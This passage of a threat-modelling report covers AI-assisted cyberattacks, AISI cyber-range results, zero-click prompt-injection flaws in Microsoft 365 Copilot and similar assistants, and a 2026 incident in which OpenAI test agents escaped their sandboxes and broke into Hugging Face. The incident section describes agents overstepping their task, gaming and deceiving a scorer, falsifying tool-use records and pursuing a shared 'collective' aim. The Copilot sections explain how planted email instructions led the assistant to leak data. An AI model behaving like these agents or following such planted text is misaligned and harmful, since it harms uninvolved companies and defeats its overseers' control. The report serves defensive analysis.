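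People in these cases still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole, so the GTG-1002 account is still fairly accurate on that point. The new report also includes technical indicators for several cases, which partly answers the earlier criticism. But Anthropic chose the most notable cases it found, so they don't show how common such attacks are or how often they fail. Anthropic also sees only how its own models are used. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would have expected a state group to build something in-house. Groups that do so won't appear in Anthropic's reports.

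Governments have also reported attacks. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) describes a breach of Canada's export-permit system, an attack that disrupted the British welfare and pensions department, and another on the European Commission. The Canadian government didn't name the attackers or link its case to the other two. It said many of the techniques were well known and that AI gave organisations less time to respond. For now, these incidents support the general concern about speed, but they provide almost no evidence of who did what at each stage.

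### The Forum's steps for a cyber threat model

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) adapts the general method to cyberattack. The analyst begins with the stages of an attack, usually taken from an existing scheme such as the Cyber Kill Chain or MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. The analyst then states assumptions about the attacker's skill, tools and resources, and about which weaknesses are in scope. The next step is to write scenarios that name the attacker, the weakness, the stages and the likely damage, and to look for the bottlenecks where a model's help would matter most. The analyst can use industry data on real break-ins to decide which weaknesses deserve attention.

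The last two steps are to link each scenario to tests of the model and to update the threat model as new incidents and test results come in. An entry based on GTG-1002, for example, would assume a skilled, well-funded group that has an account and its own attack tools. The scenario would be theft of data from a chemical manufacturer, with skilled labour as the bottleneck. A suitable test would measure how far the model gets through an intrusion with only a few human decisions. The entry could also list the arrival of a good public framework as a reason to revise it, a condition that had been met by September 2026.

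A poorly chosen test can undermine the rest of the threat model. One of the Forum's examples is SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well models fix software bugs. That skill is relevant to finding flaws, but a high score is weak evidence that a model can navigate a company's network. The Forum recommends using several kinds of evidence, including controlled trials.

Two thresholds recur in its members' policies. A model crosses the first if it gives people with limited expertise significant help with sophisticated attacks, and the second if it can carry out a whole attack without human intervention. As in biology, nobody has settled what "significant" means.

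GTG-1002 doesn't fit either threshold well, because its operators were apparently experts and they approved the main steps. The Forum notes that the policies generally contain little about highly skilled, well-resourced groups, even though these may be able to do the most harm. It suggests this may be because such groups gain less from the tools. They may gain less skill, but the model appears to have done a lot of work for GTG-1002. OpenAI's "High" threshold fits the case better, because it covers models that remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A company that uses the two common thresholds should add a third entry for experts who use a model to attack many more targets.

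### What the models can now do

The UK's AISI tests the second threshold with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over. Its range called The Last Ones has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete run in April 2026. AISI published later results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* in December 2026.

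| Range | Reported | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: small, weakly defended company network | April 2026 | Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps; Opus 4.6 averaged 16 |
| The same | May 2026 | A newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower: network with industrial control systems | May 2026 | The newer Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10; the earlier version had never finished |
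| Zero Energy: hardened network with no planted route in | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run; GPT-5.6 Sol never did |

Zero Energy matters most because AISI didn't plant a solution for the models to find. They had only a goal, and they did original security research to reach it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, an attacker can afford to fail many times. The range took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

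OpenAI had already reached a similar view of the first of these models, Astra. It said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, that it could not rule out "Critical" ability in the model. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at this level on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*.

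Outside tests broadly support the distinction between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated "High". *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular worked with OpenAI on this evaluation. Zero Energy comes close to meeting the second definition of Critical, but only if its network counts as a hardened target, and the omissions AISI lists leave room for doubt.

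### What a simulated network leaves out

The two earlier ranges had no active defenders and didn't penalize a model for setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network, so AISI wasn't testing whether it could get in. These ranges therefore test the middle of the attack chain and provide little evidence about how a model would perform at the beginning or whether anyone would notice the attack.

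Several weaknesses in Zero Energy's defenses made the attack easier. Its computers had automated protection, but it had no security team or incident response. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent updates. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had also disabled the models' own safeguards, so the result measures only the models' ability.

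Other omissions may have made the attack harder, since the range had no employees to trick and none of the forgotten old systems found on most real networks. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. He also warns that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

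AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", which is a reasonable description of the models' ability, since more computing power or a better setup could improve the score. But the result isn't a floor on risk, because a good security team might stop an attack that succeeds every time in a network with no defenders. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so Zero Energy is evidence about the autonomous threshold and only indirectly about help to beginners.

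The most useful next test for a company would include its own security team. The company could let an agent attack a copy of its network while the team works a normal shift, and record how far the agent gets and when someone first notices.

### Whether defenders gain as much

The same abilities that help an intruder find flaws in a network can help its owner find them. Anthropic gives this as its main reason for continuing to release such models, and it used Claude heavily in its own investigation of GTG-1002. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but there is some evidence for it. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a test version of its own research platform. The models found several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users, and staff fixed them.

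That exercise shows a real benefit for an organisation with engineers who can run the models and act on the findings, but it doesn't show that a small hospital would benefit. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab*, which describes a trial of frontier models in the government's own cyber defence, cautions that tests in artificial settings give a limited picture of real use.

Defenders also need to act quickly, and Haigh advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. GTG-20006's agents could rebuild its software as soon as a security product recognised it, while a defender often has to test a repair before putting it on a live system. Defenders can search their own code and networks before an attack begins, which gives them an advantage if they get access to a strong model in time. Models that anyone can download and run privately make defence harder,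 because their developers can't monitor or ban an attacker. In 2025 such models were six to ten months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. AISI has since measured a smaller gap, but cautions that this doesn't predict how soon they will match the latest jumps at the frontier.

A pathway entry should name the defenders, the stage at which they would use the model, and how long a repair would take, rather than simply subtract a general benefit to defenders from the risk. A company that scans every software release with the model and fixes serious flaws within a day can list that as a safeguard, and somebody can check whether it happens. If the likely victims have no staff to do this, the entry should note that.

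## Theft of company data: the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Unlike the intruders in the espionage cases, an attacker who hijacks a company's own assistant doesn't need an account or a stolen key to use the model. If the assistant reads email, the attacker only needs to know an employee's email address.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's mail, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security firm Aim Security, discovered that a single email could make Copilot send confidential data to an outsider. One of the firm's founders told Fortune (2025) that the researchers had spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned. Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The researchers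 published their findings on 11 June.

Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical) on CVSS, the standard severity scale. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high), according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It also said that nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks, as SC Media reported in *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

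### How an email could take data out

The attacker sends an employee an email containing planted instructions, which she doesn't have to open. Later she asks Copilot an ordinary question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with other material that seems relevant. The model follows the planted instructions, gathers confidential information that the employee is allowed to read, and puts it in an outside web address in its answer. When the app displays the answer, it automatically contacts that address and sends the data with the request.

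Security researchers call this a zero-click flaw because the victim doesn't have to click on anything. She does have to use Copilot, which her employer provides for her work.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how each of Microsoft's three defences failed. The prompt-injection classifier missed the planted text. The filter that removes outside links missed one form of link. The app would load content only from approved sites, but one of these, a Microsoft service, could fetch content from any address, so it passed the request on. A company that keeps a list of approved destinations should therefore check what each destination can contact.

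The employee did nothing wrong, and more training wouldn't have helped her. The finders' report, which Cato Networks (2025) now hosts, concludes that no user behaviour or administrator setting they knew of could have prevented the attack. The attack didn't require the model to have bad intentions, because the model was only following instructions. Ordinary permission checks didn't help because Copilot opened only files that the employee could open herself.

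A chat model without tools doesn't have this pathway, because it receives no email and has no company files to search. A user could paste a doctored email into the chat, but the attacker could obtain at most what was already in that conversation, and only if the chat window loaded outside links.

No attacks are known, but customers can't easily check whether any occurred, because usually only the provider has the relevant records. In ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, the outgoing request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and company network might have shown no trace of the theft. A threat model shouldn't treat this pathway as hypothetical, since attackers already use prompt injection. GTG-50020, for example, used it to steal an AI vendor's credentials.

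### The lethal trifecta

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a simple test for this class of flaw. An agent is open to data theft if it combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to text that an attacker could have written
- a way to communicate with the outside world

Copilot had all three. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", lists more than a dozen earlier products with the same problem, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route for sending data to the attacker, though the models could still follow planted instructions.

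The table applies the test to the three kinds of tool access.

| Tool access | Private data | Outsiders' text | Way out | All three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, logged in nowhere | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Browser, logged in as the employee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code execution on company files, no network | Yes | Only if an outsider wrote one of the files | No | No |
| Code execution on company files, with network | Yes | Yes, through downloads | Yes | Yes |
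| Mail connector, read only | Yes | Yes | Only if the app loads outside links | Sometimes |
| Mail connector, read and send | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ticket connector, read and reply to customers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two kinds of access that are each fairly safe alone can complete the trifecta together. A read-only mail connector supplies private data and text from strangers, and a browser that isn't logged in to any account can send the data out. ShadowLeak used this combination in Deep Research, which was connected to Gmail and the web. Willison worries particularly about the Model Context Protocol because it encourages people to mix tools from different sources, and no single vendor sees the whole set. A company should therefore apply the test to the whole agent each time someone adds a connector.

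How the data gets out is the easiest part to overlook. Copilot couldn't send email by itself, so an analyst who looked only for a "send" function would have missed the leak. The data could leave through the app that displayed Copilot's answers. Any web request can carry data, including one that loads a picture, and so can a link that a user might click.

The three parts also don't have to occur in the same conversation. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes CoSnitch, a set of flaws in the consumer version of Copilot. One flaw let a malicious web page plant instructions in the assistant's permanent memory when a user asked Copilot to summarize the page. The instructions stayed there even after the user changed their password. If an agent has memory, a page it reads on Monday can affect what it does with the payroll file on Friday,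 so the test has to cover everything the agent has read since someone last cleared its memory.

### What the rule costs

Willison concludes that people who combine tools themselves should never grant all three at once. The rule is easy to check, and it works even if the model follows every planted instruction.

But the rule excludes much of what companies want from an assistant. An agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and replies must have access to private data, read text from strangers and be able to send data out. To follow the rule, the company must remove one of these capabilities. It could have a person send the replies, restrict the agent to mail from colleagues, or keep it away from the order database, but each of these makes the product worse. The security researcher Ori Lahav makes the same point about a later Copilot flaw, arguing that the elements that make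 AI useful are the ones that create the risk.

Splitting the work between two agents can recover some of the usefulness. The first agent reads the outside mail without access to private data and fills in a form with fixed fields, such as an order number and a choice from five kinds of complaint. The second agent sees only the form and looks up the order. An attacker can still put a false order number in the form, but can't pass on a paragraph of instructions. This works well for routine requests but badly for long, unusual complaints, which are probably where staff most want help.

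The rule also covers only data theft. The agent that prepares payments from invoices can lose money without revealing private data, and a hijacked agent can delete files without contacting anyone outside. A threat model needs separate entries for those harms.

### Measured success rates in 2026

Companies that can't follow the rule depend partly on the model's resistance to planted text. Developers now publish measurements of this resistance, but a rate means little without the test conditions. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted every attack in one coding test. When the same model operated a graphical desktop, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, VentureBeat reports.

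Two system cards give results for later models. In July, Anthropic published results for Opus 5 on a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with AISI, AISI's US counterpart and several AI developers. Anthropic also ran tests with adaptive attackers, who change their attacks based on what works. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported results on a larger set of Gray Swan attacks in September.

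| Model and setting | Extra safeguards | Attempts | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, graphical desktop | Off | 1 | 17.8% |
| The same | Off | 200 | 78.6% |
| The same | On | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 5, 1,130 Gray Swan attacks | Off | 1 | 0.2% |
| The same | Off | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same 1,130 attacks | Unknown | 1 | 3.1% |
| The same | Unknown | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 1,810 Gray Swan attacks | On | 15 | 8.5% |
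| Opus 5, coding, adaptive attacker | Off | 200 per scenario | 13 of 40 scenarios |
| The same | On | 200 per scenario | 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Opus 5, browser, adaptive attacker | Off | 10 per scenario | 11 of 129 scenarios |
| The same | On | 10 per scenario | None of 129 |

The Opus 5 rows for coding and the browser are for the model with extended thinking, in which it reasons at length before acting.

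The table doesn't show that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as GPT-6 Astra, because the two developers used different sets of attacks. The larger set seems to be harder, since the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol after 15 attempts was 27.0 percent on it and 20.0 percent on the smaller one. Each developer also reports its own model's results. GPT-6 Astra did much better in OpenAI's internal test, resisting 99.79 percent of indirect attacks, but OpenAI also trained the model using the same kind of automated attacker, so the Gray Swan result is the better one to cite.

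The adaptive tests are harsher than real life in one way, because the attacker could practise directly on the test scenarios. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts may give him away. But the test scenarios can't include every strange document that a real company receives.

Newer models are clearly better overall, but a more capable model isn't always more resistant to injection. In the browser test without safeguards, 29.7 percent of attempts against Mythos 5 succeeded, compared with 3.7 percent against Opus 5 and about 1 percent against the smaller Sonnet 5. A company that changes models should repeat its injection tests, even if the new model is more capable.

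*Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (The Decoder) reports an impressive result, with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, but the defense could still fail in up to about 2.3 percent of similar scenarios. A public experiment that Willison (2026) discusses also leaves some risk open. About 6,000 attempts to hijack an AI assistant failed, which suggests a success rate below roughly 0.05 percent for attempts of that quality. Willison still advises against using such a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more skilled attacker might get through.

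### From one attempt to many

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2 percent, a single attempt is almost certain to fail, but the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is about 86 percent.

Published figures show that real attempts aren't independent. GPT-5.6 Sol's single-attempt success rate of 3.1 percent would give about 38 percent after 15 attempts, but the measured rate is 20.0 percent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a single-attempt success rate of 4.7 percent for Opus 4.5, an older model. The formula predicts over 99 percent after 100 attempts, but the measured rate was 63 percent. Attacks almost always fail in some scenarios and repeatedly succeed in others, so repeated attempts against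 one target gain less than the formula suggests.

This is only moderately reassuring, because an attacker can also try many targets. Suppose he sends the same text to 1,000 companies and the average success rate is again 0.2 percent. He can expect two victims on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. But if the companies use the same model in the same product, the text will tend to work on many of them or on none, so he is more likely to get no victims but also more likely to get hundreds at once. Anthropic also warns that one text planted on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it.

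The evidence field of a pathway entry should therefore give the attack's success rate per attempt, its success rate after many attempts, and an estimate of how many outside texts the agent reads. An attacker has far more opportunities against an agent that reads 500 emails a day than against one that reads ten contracts a month.

### The flaws of 2026

Flaws like EchoLeak persisted as models improved. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more ways in which an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without a click. Largely the same research team found them, after moving to Cato Networks when that company bought Aim Security. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft's injection defences failed against all three, and Cato knew of no affected customers. One flaw leaked data through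 an image, another through the background processing of a generated document, and the third through Copilot's code execution. Microsoft scored the code execution flaw at 8.6.

Code execution should have been the safest of the three routes, because Microsoft's documentation described the sandbox, the isolated environment where the code runs, as blocking outgoing traffic, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*. Rubrik, another security company, had already found a related weakness in Copilot, called ChatMate. Head Topics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出* reports that the sandbox had no internet connection but the machine layer beneath it did. After a victim uploaded a doctored document, the attacker could question the victim's Copilot directly, while the victim saw only a harmless answer. Microsoft fixed the flaw in April 2026. These cases are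 a good reason to test whether a sandbox can reach the internet rather than copy the vendor's description into the threat model.

Attackers can also reach company data through links and add-ons. SearchLeak, another Copilot flaw that Microsoft rated critical and fixed, could expose mail, calendars and files after one click on a link that didn't look suspicious, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes a malicious add-on for Copilot Cowork that could take commands from an attacker's server and send back mail, documents and chat history. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) mentions ZombieAgent, a variant of ShadowLeak that used ChatGPT's connections to other apps to steal data without the user clicking anything.

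Most of these flaws are in Microsoft products, but that doesn't show that other assistants are safer. Copilot is widely used and has access to a lot of company data, so researchers have good reason to examine it. Many of these researchers also sell security products, which gives them an incentive to make the flaws sound dramatic. The vendor's fix and the CVE number, which identifies an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, are better evidence than the researchers' descriptions.

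### Detecting attacks or limiting reach

Some safeguards try to recognise an attack. Others limit what a hijacked agent can do, whatever the model decides.

| Safeguard | Must it recognise the attack? | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to ignore planted text | Yes | Someone finds a new phrasing |
| Classifier on incoming text | Yes | The planted text looks like normal business mail |
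| Classifier on outgoing actions | Yes, from the action | The harmful action looks routine |
| Narrower read access | No | The remaining data can still leak |
| Blocked outside connections | No | An approved service passes the data on |
| Human approval before anything leaves | Only the person must | People approve without reading |

Detection has improved a good deal. Anthropic's strongest setting for browser agents combines a check on incoming text with a classifier that can block dangerous actions, and an attack has to get past both. No attack succeeded against that setting in 129 scenarios. Companies like this approach because it lets the agent keep all its access.

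The weakness of a filter is that the attacker can keep changing the wording. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch "95% of attacks", which he considers a failing grade in web security. The security writer Bruce Schneier thinks preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, though developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases (*Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, 2026). Both can be right, because a filter that stops nearly every attack is worth having even though nobody can list in advance the attacks it will miss.

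Limits on what a model can reach can also fail, as the sandboxes did. But those failures were ordinary engineering mistakes, which an engineer can look for by trying to open a connection from inside the sandbox. No comparable test can show that a model will resist every possible email.

Limits on what an agent can access also reduce the loss when an attack succeeds. If a support agent can open only the record of the customer whose ticket it is handling, an attacker who hijacks it through his own ticket gets only his own record, which he could have asked for anyway. If the agent can open the whole customer database, he could get everyone's records.

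The limits help even when there is no attacker, because an agent can't disclose a file that it has no permission to open. In OpenAI's deliberately difficult office tasks, which had ambiguous instructions and complex permissions, GPT-6 Astra improperly disclosed data in 4.3 percent of cases. Giving it a written policy on when to ask the user for approval didn't help, and the rate was 4.5 percent.

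A sensible order is to remove access the agent doesn't need, then block the routes by which data can leave, and then add detection for the remaining risk. A company that starts with detection tends to use it to justify granting more access. Detection alone isn't enough for material such as payroll or patient records, and an agent that can read them should lack at least one of the trifecta's other parts.

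### When data theft is catastrophic

Most data theft belongs in an ordinary security review. If an attacker steals one company's sales forecasts, the loss may be expensive, but the company can replace its passwords, notify its customers and keep operating. Security teams already have procedures for such thefts, and a frontier threat model that covered them all would be too long to use.

A CVSS score measures technical properties of a flaw, such as how easily an attacker can reach it and whether they need a login. It doesn't account for what a particular company keeps in its mailboxes, so EchoLeak's score of 9.3 would be the same for a bakery and for a laboratory that works with dangerous pathogens. The score therefore isn't enough to decide which document a flaw belongs in.

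Theft can become catastrophic because of what the stolen material makes possible. Access codes for a power grid, unpublished details of a dangerous pathogen, or the weights of a frontier model (the files that contain the trained model) could each supply a missing step in another harm pathway. The entry for the theft should then refer to the entry for the later harm and use the same severity rating.

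The flaw could also have caused a large total loss by affecting many companies. Reddy and Gujral report that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024. If one planted text had worked on a tenth of them and cost each a million dollars, the losses would have reached the billion dollars specified in SB 53. It's doubtful that stolen information counts as "property damage" under that law, but a company can take the loss seriously without settling the legal question.

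The main argument against treating such theft as catastrophic is that the provider can fix a shared service for everyone at once, as Microsoft did. But Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, and between roughly one and three and a half months to fix the ReLeak flaws. Those delays did no known harm because the finders kept quiet. If criminals had found the flaws first, Microsoft might not have known there was anything to fix.

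The provider and its customers may therefore classify the same flaw differently. A zero-click leak belongs in the frontier threat model of a provider whose assistant serves thousands of companies. For a customer with ordinary business data, it belongs in the security review, with a named person responsible for it. The customer should move it to the threat model if the agent can read something that would let a thief severely harm people outside the company.

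## Unauthorised action by the model itself: the Hugging Face incident

An attack like EchoLeak needs an outsider who wants the data. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being asked to. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI published two accounts of it and let outside investigators read the agents' reasoning.

### The task and the missing safeguards

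OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol drove most of the activity. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, accounted for about 5 percent of the agents involved, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

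OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests in its products so that it could measure the models' full ability. The agents also ran without the products' standing instructions and without auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. OpenAI's monitors for the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting, didn't cover these evaluations. Removing the classifiers made sense in a test of ability, but the lack of monitoring is harder to defend because monitoring an agent doesn't lower its score.

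That left isolation as the main safeguard. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access, but agents found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the main unapproved message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

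Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. ExploitGym estimates that the specified flaw can't be used to retrieve the flag in roughly 30 to 40 percent of the target programs.

### What the agents reached

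The agents found Hugging Face users' credentials already exposed on the internet and combined them with previously unknown flaws in the company's systems. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They also obtained production credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent altered a private repository and proposed a code change, which never reached the live product.

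The agents also took over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. The agents stored files in a user's account on another service, which OpenAI doesn't name. By 19 July, agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

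Each agent's "blast radius", to use the term from OpenAI's own guide to agent security, should have been one sandbox, but it included companies that had no part in the test and no control over what access the agents had.

### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the agents reached Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
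| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July response did not learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity brought down an internal service, and staff found that agents had administrator access to it | They rebuilt the service, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
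| 13 July | Hugging Face was responding to an intrusion | It cut off the agents' access, and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations, and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws attention to the June alert. The monitoring tool worked that day, and the people who received the alert had already linked it to the message board, but they apparently had no rule that such behaviour should stop a test. A pathway entry that lists "monitoring" as a safeguard should therefore also name who receives the alert and what that person must stop.

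The agents' activity against OpenAI triggered the alert on 19 July. That activity had not contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. Without the alert, OpenAI would probably still have learned of its role, because Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. But Hugging Face would then have had to work out who was responsible, after the damage was done.

Cleaning up after the first intrusion didn't prevent the next one. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. A pathway can therefore start from material that another agent left in a shared system.

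### Why the agents attacked

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They examined about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' reasoning. In this section, an agent "believed" or "wanted" something if it wrote so in those transcripts.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without exploiting the target programs. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they obtained each flag, so they began looking for ways to deceive it. METR thinks the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online.

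Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 percent, and the solutions or records for about 30 percent. This split is rough because an AI model made the classifications and METR didn't have time to check them carefully. The overlap in interests suggests that the two accounts differ mostly in emphasis.

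The agents had misunderstood the scoring. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flags, so the agents could have passed by submitting the ones they already had. Instead, they broke into another company to look for information that couldn't have improved their scores. An analyst who asks only what an agent stands to gain would have missed this pathway, because the agents acted on a mistaken idea of how OpenAI would judge them.

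The agents understood the limits of their task, though. One carried on with the attack after writing, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90 percent joined in. A few refused, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access). METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

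An agent could also set aside its doubts because of another agent's message. One agent had written that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation, although the second agent had no more authority than it did. Companies that run several agents together should let them read each other's messages but not treat those messages as permission to act.

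### The pathway from a legitimate task

Without its technical details, the incident is a pathway that could begin with almost any assignment. The table puts it into the eight fields.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source of harm | The model itself |
| Starting point | An agent with a legitimate task, plenty of time, and no permitted way to finish |
| Steps | The agent meets an obstacle; it looks for a way around; it finds access that offers one; it uses that access although the task doesn't allow it; a third party suffers an intrusion or loses data |
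| Tools needed | Code execution, a route to outside systems, and credentials that the agent holds or finds |
| Bottleneck | In a sealed test, the isolation; in a product with internet access, whether the model stops at the limit of its task |
| Evidence | The July 2026 incident, reconstructed by OpenAI and in part by METR; AISI's tests of unrequested attacks |
| Safeguards | A permitted way to report an impossible task (obstacle); narrow access and no stray credentials (way around); monitoring with a duty to stop the run (before the third party is affected) |
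| Remaining uncertainty | How often models do this in ordinary work, with their usual safeguards running |

The same steps could occur in an office. Suppose an insurer's AI agent needs a treatment record from a hospital's website to process a claim. The site rejects its login, but the agent finds a doctor's password in an old email and uses it to download the record. The insurer wanted the record, and a human approving the claim might see only that the file is complete. The harm falls on the hospital and its patients, who never agreed to the agent's access.

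The first safeguard in the table, letting an agent mark a task as impossible without penalty, is the cheapest, and companies could easily overlook it. It gives the agent less reason to look for a workaround. OpenAI now plans to reward models in training for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

### Whether the agents had a hidden goal

A model might also take unauthorised action to pursue a long-term goal it hides from its developers. It would behave well in tests, gain trust and access, and act once it expected to succeed. Several of Anthropic's eight sabotage pathways could start this way. The Hugging Face pathway requires different tests and safeguards.

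| | Getting around an obstacle | Pursuing a hidden long-term goal |
|---|---|---|
| What the model is trying to do | Finish its task, or get credit for finishing | Something beyond the task that it conceals |
| When it crosses a limit | When it gets stuck | When it has an opportunity and expects no one to notice |
| Effect of giving it a solvable task | Removes most of the reason | Only delays the action |
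| What its written reasoning is likely to show | The plan, often quite openly | Possibly nothing, or something misleading |
| A useful test | An impossible task with a forbidden way around it | A chance to do harm that appears to be unmonitored |

The incident mostly fits the middle column. The agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, and most of their deception targeted the automatic scorer. METR found falsified records of tool use in about 7 percent of the transcripts, but these were small and obvious tests of the method. It found little reasoning about how to avoid detection by people, and the clearest examples involved Hugging Face, where agents gave harmful changes innocent-looking descriptions.

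Some agents drifted from their own tasks and worked for what they called the "collective". Of the 100 agents in METR's sample, 66 expressed interest in gaining access or credentials for general use. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others, and agents near the end of their time passed their notes to successors, so a shared aim outlasted individual agents. OpenAI says the models had learned to cooperate in training with several agents and kept doing so where nobody had allowed it. This seems more likely than a secret plan, but a company would still want to know that a group of agents can develop an aim that no human gave them.

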